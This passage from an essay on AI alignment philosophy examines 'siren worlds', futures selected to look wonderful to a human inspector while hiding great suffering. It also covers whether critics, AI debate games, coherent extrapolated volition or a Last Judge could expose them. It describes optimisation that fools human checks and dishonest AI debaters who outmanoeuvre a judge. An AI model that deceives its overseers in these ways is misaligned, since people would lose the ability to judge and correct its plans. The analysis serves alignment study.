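At a score of 4, the mistake is harmless because sirens are scarce there on either estimate. At a score of 8, the inspector expects about one world in nine to be a siren, but nearly all of them are. Even the inspector's own estimate is high enough to make them avoid worlds with that score, but they would still set their standard too high. By their figures, the best standard is about 6.8, where they expect an average value of 3.4 but would actually get −55. Someone who knew the true rate would set the standard at about 4.6 and get 2.3.

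An inspector can also be too suspicious. If they thought one world in a thousand was a siren, they would accept anything above about 1, and the result would be worth 0.9. That is less than half of what they could have had, but the loss is tiny compared with the other inspector's, even though both were wrong by a factor of a thousand. The losses differ so much because sirens in this example are much worse than ordinary worlds are good. In the example of Ruth and the machine, where good and bad plans had equal stakes, too much self-distrust was the worse mistake.

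Ruth can find out how often she gives in to her phone, because by the next morning she knows what she did. An inspector can't find out how often sirens fool them, because a siren they approved would still look wonderful, and they learned nothing from the sirens they rejected about the ones that would fool them.

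## Would critics or longer reflection see through a siren world?

An inspector who can't recognise a siren world by looking at it might still learn what is wrong with it from a critic. This works only if the problem can be explained, and in *Can there be an indescribable hellworld?*, Armstrong asks whether it always can. He defines a hellworld as a world that is terrible by our own standards, such as one where huge numbers of simulated people are tortured. It is indescribable if nobody, however honest and clever, could explain to us what makes it terrible.

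A good enough critic could expose any siren world if every hellworld has a flaw that someone can describe. Otherwise, criticism isn't enough, because a world could withstand every honest objection and still be terrible.

### Does every terrible world have a describable flaw?

At first sight, indescribable hellworlds must be possible. People can take in only a finite amount of information, and Armstrong thinks they can take in much less without their values changing. One reader who doubted this was asked whether anyone could sit through a ten-year lecture and come out with the same values. A powerful AI could presumably build a world whose horrors would take too long to explain within these limits, and there is no reason to think that all the worlds too complicated to describe are good.

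But explaining why a world is bad may take far less time than describing it, because the explanation only has to cover what makes it bad. One commenter compared such an explanation to a mathematical proof, which picks out the few steps that establish a result, so others can check it without trusting the person who found it.

Armstrong thinks a trustworthy AI could always give some explanation of this kind. Because people's values are vague and changeable, anyone who claims that a world violates them needs a procedure for working out what those values are. The AI could then name the value that the world violates and point to the part of the procedure that produced it. If the AI couldn't do even this, Armstrong can't see how the value could be ours.

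That is a good argument against worlds that are bad for reasons no one could ever explain. It is less reassuring about siren worlds, because an inspector who is already delighted with one may hear a true explanation of what is wrong with it and remain unmoved. For example, they may give little weight to the objection that the world violates a value they would hold after two centuries of thought.

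Commenters looked for counterexamples. One imagined a world much like ours in which animals, and people who can't speak, feel pain far worse than anything on Earth but show no sign of it. Armstrong pointed out that the commenter had just described this hidden suffering. But besides having the general idea, an inspector would need to know whether the particular world they were examining was like this.

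Another commenter thought it would be fairly easy to detect worlds whose own inhabitants suffer, since we could look for suffering without first working out everything people value. The harder cases would resemble *Brave New World*, where people are content but shallow, and the commenter doubted that these count as hellworlds. Someone replied that nobody may be able to find suffering that a superintelligence has hidden. The commenter accepted this but still thought looking for suffering was the easier problem.

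### Critics who can argue against anything

Even if every siren world has a describable flaw, we still need to find an honest critic. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski points out that training an AI to argue against proposals isn't enough, because it would learn to produce clever arguments against almost anything, including good worlds. He therefore also assumes that every bad argument has a flaw someone can explain, so that critics could expose one another's mistakes.

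Demski turns this into a game for two AI systems and a human judge. One system proposes something, and the two take turns replying. If the judge finds a reply decisive, the player who made it gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Either player can concede without losing points. In his example, somebody has found $100 and the first player suggests buying a kitten. The second objects that the person may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and the first answers that a friend would take the kitten.

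Suppose a criticism convinces the judge with probability *r*, and the other player then defeats it with probability *s*. If we ignore later rounds, making the criticism is worth *r* − 2*s* and conceding is worth 0. The figures are invented.

| Criticism | Convinces the judge | Then loses to a reply | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, when the truth is easier to defend | 80% | 10% | 0.6 |
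| False, when the truth is easier to defend | 80% | 70% | −0.6 |
| True, when there is a persuasive reply to anything | 80% | 70% | −0.6 |

In the first two rows, the scoring works as intended, because a critic gains by exposing a siren and loses by falsely criticizing a good world. In the last row, an honest critic scores better by keeping quiet. Honest critics also keep quiet when a world is good, because they have nothing to object to, so an inspector who hears no objections can't tell the two situations apart.

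Demski accepts that the game may settle into honest or dishonest patterns, and that steering it towards honesty is an unsolved problem. After a discussion with a reader, he conceded that if a dishonest player can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest debate from a dishonest one. A siren's designer could make this worse by choosing a world whose flaws are especially hard to demonstrate in a debate. Armstrong expects trustworthy debate to rule out hellworlds, but he is very sceptical that anyone can build a trustworthy AI, and thinks that anyone who did would probably have solved the whole problem.

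### Coherent extrapolated volition

Instead of listening to a critic, people could rely on what they themselves would think if they knew more. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposes this for humanity as a whole. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Yudkowsky uses the word "volition" for what Fred would want if he knew better.

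Under the proposal, an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far to trust them.

| Measure | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | How unpredictable the extrapolated wish is | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow |
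| Muddle | How far the wish contradicts itself | If you got a banana you wouldn't want it, and if you didn't you would complain |
| Distance | How hard it would be to explain the wish to you now | You might agree at once, agree after years of education, or never understand |

Ruth's preference cycle is an example of muddle, and her uncertainty about whether she will give in to the phone tonight adds spread. Yudkowsky's method can give a muddled wish less influence, so it doesn't have to force her preferences into a ranking. In a group, a strong and clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and muddled one held by 60%.

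The method can also disregard a wish. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and claims to be protecting other people. If his real motive is hatred, and he would be horrified by the murder once he hated Steve less, Yudkowsky doesn't count the murder as part of Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls this judgement medium-distance because Fred wouldn't readily accept it today.

The proposal treats doubt as a reason for caution, and requires much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this might justify stopping people from destroying cheesecakes, but not filling everyone's life with them. If spread and muddle are too great, the AI should ask a programmer or shut itself down rather than guess.

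This caution would help against a siren world if some extrapolated selves still objected to it, even without being able to explain why to anyone alive today, but not if they had all come to approve of it. Selves who have changed a great deal may also agree on little. A commenter on *CEV* argues that people's wishes are harder to make cohere the further we extrapolate them, and would rather start with what people agree on and extrapolate that.

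Yudkowsky meant the method as a starting point that could replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favoured something else. He began to revise it within days, worrying that rules requiring compromise would make the programmers' early mistakes hard to undo. Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* recommends it only to people who are extremely confident they can align a very advanced AI with complicated goals.

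### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky also considers a final check by a person he calls the Last Judge. This person, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would look at the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer only yes or no.

But a good future might also horrify the judge. Yudkowsky imagines Americans from 1800 seeing the year 2000. Even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. He expects something in any future to shock us, however good that future is, and asks whether people in the past should be able to veto the future. He leaves open whether a Last Judge is necessary.

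How strongly the judge's approval suggests a good future depends on what the bad futures look like. Suppose the AI's plan is equally likely to lead to a good future or a bad one, and the judge approves 60% of good futures and rejects the rest because they are too shocking.

| Bad futures | Judge approves | Chance that an approved future is good |
|---|---|---|
| Look bad | 10% of them | 86% |
| Are sirens | 90% of them | 40% |

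In the second row, approval is a bad sign. Before the judge looked, the chance of a good future was 50%.

A bad future is unlikely to be a siren if nothing in the process favoured futures that impress the judge. A Last Judge who looks at one outcome is therefore much safer than an inspector who searches through billions. But this protection disappears if the programmers respond to each veto by adjusting the AI and trying again. If every attempt leads to a bad future with an independent 1% chance of fooling the judge, the judge has a 63% chance of approving one within a hundred attempts.

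### What would a better-informed self advise?

Philosophers had already developed similar ideas about what is good for a person. Loeb (1995) traces them to the intuitions that a person's good must be connected to what motivates them and that their motives improve when they are better informed. For example, someone who wants to drink a glass of bleach because they think it is water would change their mind if they knew what it was.

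Ideal adviser theories ask what a person's fully informed self would advise their ordinary self to do. Asking what the informed self would want for itself doesn't work. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* gives the example of someone who wants to see a film and should look up when it starts. Their fully informed self already knows the time, so it has no wish to look it up.

An adviser of this kind would need to know what each possible life is like. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view of all the lives we might lead, but doubts whether any one point of view could take them all in. David Sobel raised a similar worry in 1994, along with four objections to these theories.

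Sobel's first objection is that a person's outlook changes, so they have many ideal advisers who may disagree. The next two objections assume that the adviser can judge some lives only by living them. To stop one life from affecting how they experience the next, the adviser would have to forget each life before starting another, then remember them all at the end. The second objection is that suddenly remembering a life may be very different from living it, and the third is that the process might drive the adviser mad. The fourth is that an adviser used to near-perfection might see an ordinary life as we would see life with severe brain damage, and conclude that the person would be better off dead.

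*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* answers the first three objections with a parliament. A computer would simulate several versions of the person, starting from different times and developing in different ways, and let them vote and trade. Nobody would have to live every life or lose their memory. The parliament would still need a voting rule, and the choice of rule can matter a lot, as it did with Ruth's twelve subagents. Its members would also lack experience of most possible lives, so they could misjudge those lives. This may be tolerable if the parliament only has to give useful guidance, but not if its verdict is meant to define what is good.

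In the discussion of that article, Yudkowsky suggests that Sobel's fourth objection relies on the known bias of feeling losses about twice as strongly as equal gains. An adviser without this bias wouldn't treat ordinary life as a terrible loss. He also doubts that living a life always makes someone a better judge of it. A version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was wonderful, and he doesn't want that to count as a reason to give him any. By the same reasoning, an inspector's delight after a year in a siren world might show only how the year had changed them.

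Shemmer (2011) argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self can't reasonably want me to adopt a desire that I have no rational way of acquiring, so its recommendations depend on what it could reliably convey to me. An adviser who had discovered an indescribable hellworld would face this problem.

### Why idealise at all?

*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) responds to a more basic challenge from the philosopher David Enoch. He argues that if desires are what make things good, we lose the usual reason for improving people's desires, which is that improved desires help them discover what is good. Similarly, we replace a watch's battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch tracks it better. If whatever the watch showed were automatically the right time, a new battery couldn't make it more accurate.

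Sobel replies that we have a simpler reason, which is that people should know what they are choosing. Someone who wants to find out which ice cream they like best should rinse their mouth between flavours to taste each one properly. They can do this without believing that a correct favourite exists apart from their tastes. Enoch conceded that his argument doesn't defeat theories that openly revise our ordinary idea of value, but he maintains in his later reply, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, that the problem remains.

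Sobel's reason explains why an inspector should know about a siren world's hidden suffering. It doesn't obviously justify centuries of reflection or making people kinder, since both do more than inform people about their options.

Better-informed selves may also keep disagreeing. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, asks whether idealised advisers could still rank the same options differently, and how to combine their views if they did. Suppose one simulated Ruth spends her first century among novelists and another spends it nursing the sick. Both eventually learn all the facts, but they disagree about whether a great novel is worth years of loneliness, so more information won't settle the question.

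Someone could ask the real Ruth which century she would rather trust, but she wanted an adviser because she distrusts her own judgement. Asking the simulated Ruths doesn't help either, since each may well approve of the life that formed her.

### Reflection that approves of itself

In *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems*, Armstrong argues that this kind of self-approval can make reflection end badly. A person trying to make their values consistent stops when they no longer want to change anything. By then, they are judging the result only by their new values, not by the ones that led them to start.

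Mistakes along the way make the person more likely to stop too soon. Someone who values both individual freedom and the survival of traditional cultures will find the two hard to balance, and could make this much easier by giving one up. The remaining values would then be more consistent, and would give the person little reason to bring the lost one back. Ruth could end her preference cycle in the same way by ceasing to care about writing. Her remaining preference, for friends over her phone, would be consistent. A person exploring possible futures could also become so attached to one that they abandoned their objections to it.

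Small risks add up over a long period. Suppose someone has ten values, and each has a 0.1% chance of being lost in each year of reflection. If lost values never return, the person will typically have about six left after 500 years, with only a 0.7% chance of keeping all ten. But if each lost value has a 1% chance of returning each year, they will typically have about nine. The argument therefore depends heavily on how often people regain lost values, which Armstrong does not measure.

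One remedy he suggests is to stay close to the starting point. This limits the damage, but it also limits moral progress, since an American of 1800 who followed it might have kept slavery. A milder version would let people change a great deal but have them compare the result directly with where they began. One commenter noticed that a series of apparent improvements can leave someone worse off than at the start, a preference cycle that only the direct comparison reveals. But the person making the comparison must still have enough of their old outlook to notice what they have lost.

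Another suggestion is that reflection shouldn't make a person's morality less complex. Armstrong had proposed a similar requirement, that the final values be about as complex as human values are expected to be. Such a requirement would catch someone who kept only one value and discarded the rest. However, a commenter pointed out that replacing separate moral rules for different races with one rule for everyone makes morality simpler, and most people would consider that a clear improvement. The requirement also wouldn't rule out a morality that is complex but terrible.

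The commenter Kaj Sotala questioned the search for an endpoint. Societies have never reached a final set of values, and if values adapt to circumstances, they may never do so. We might do better to ask how we want values to change. Another commenter suggested that events shouldn't change faster than people's opinions of them, so that each generation would more or less get what it wanted. This approach avoids stopping too soon, but people can also lose values gradually. A third commenter observed that Westerners largely stopped honouring their ancestors because it took effort, though it didn't conflict much with their other values.

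To judge a process, we also need to tell growth from corruption. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, examines a difficulty with the idea that people can create new selves by acquiring new values. If the new values follow from the old ones, the person hasn't really changed, but if they don't, it is hard to see what reason the old self had to choose them. Callard's wider account of aspiration describes people who work towards values they don't yet fully grasp, such as someone who takes a music class hoping to learn to love music. Inspecting Armstrong's siren world would feel much the same, because the world confirms the inspector's half-formed ideas about a worthwhile life.

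### Being wrong about what is good

Whether even ideal reflection could be wrong about a siren world depends partly on what goodness is. A moral realist thinks some things are good or bad regardless of what anyone thinks of them. One kind of anti-realist thinks value depends on people's attitudes, perhaps those they would have after ideal reflection.

| What happens to the inspector | Moral realist | Anti-realist |
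|---|---|---|
| They don't know about the suffering | They are wrong about the facts, and so about how good the world is | They approve of something they would reject if they knew |
| They learn about it, but the world has changed their values | They have become worse at recognising what is bad | They have abandoned their earlier values, which is a mistake only if those values, or the ones they would have reached without interference, are the ones that count |
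| They know everything and still approve after ideal reflection | The world may be terrible all the same | The world is not terrible by the inspector's standards |

Realists and anti-realists agree about the first case, which includes the siren world in Armstrong's original story as long as the inspector would still object to the suffering. In the second case, the realist can appeal to a standard outside the inspector, while the anti-realist has to say which changes of mind are legitimate. Armstrong's argument about reflection leaves the same question open.

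In the third case, the realist can accept that a hellworld could exist that no amount of thought would expose, but has no extra way of detecting one. The anti-realist can deny that such a world is bad by the inspector's standards, provided the reflection was ideal. But the world is terrible by its inhabitants' standards if they are in agony and desperately want it to stop.
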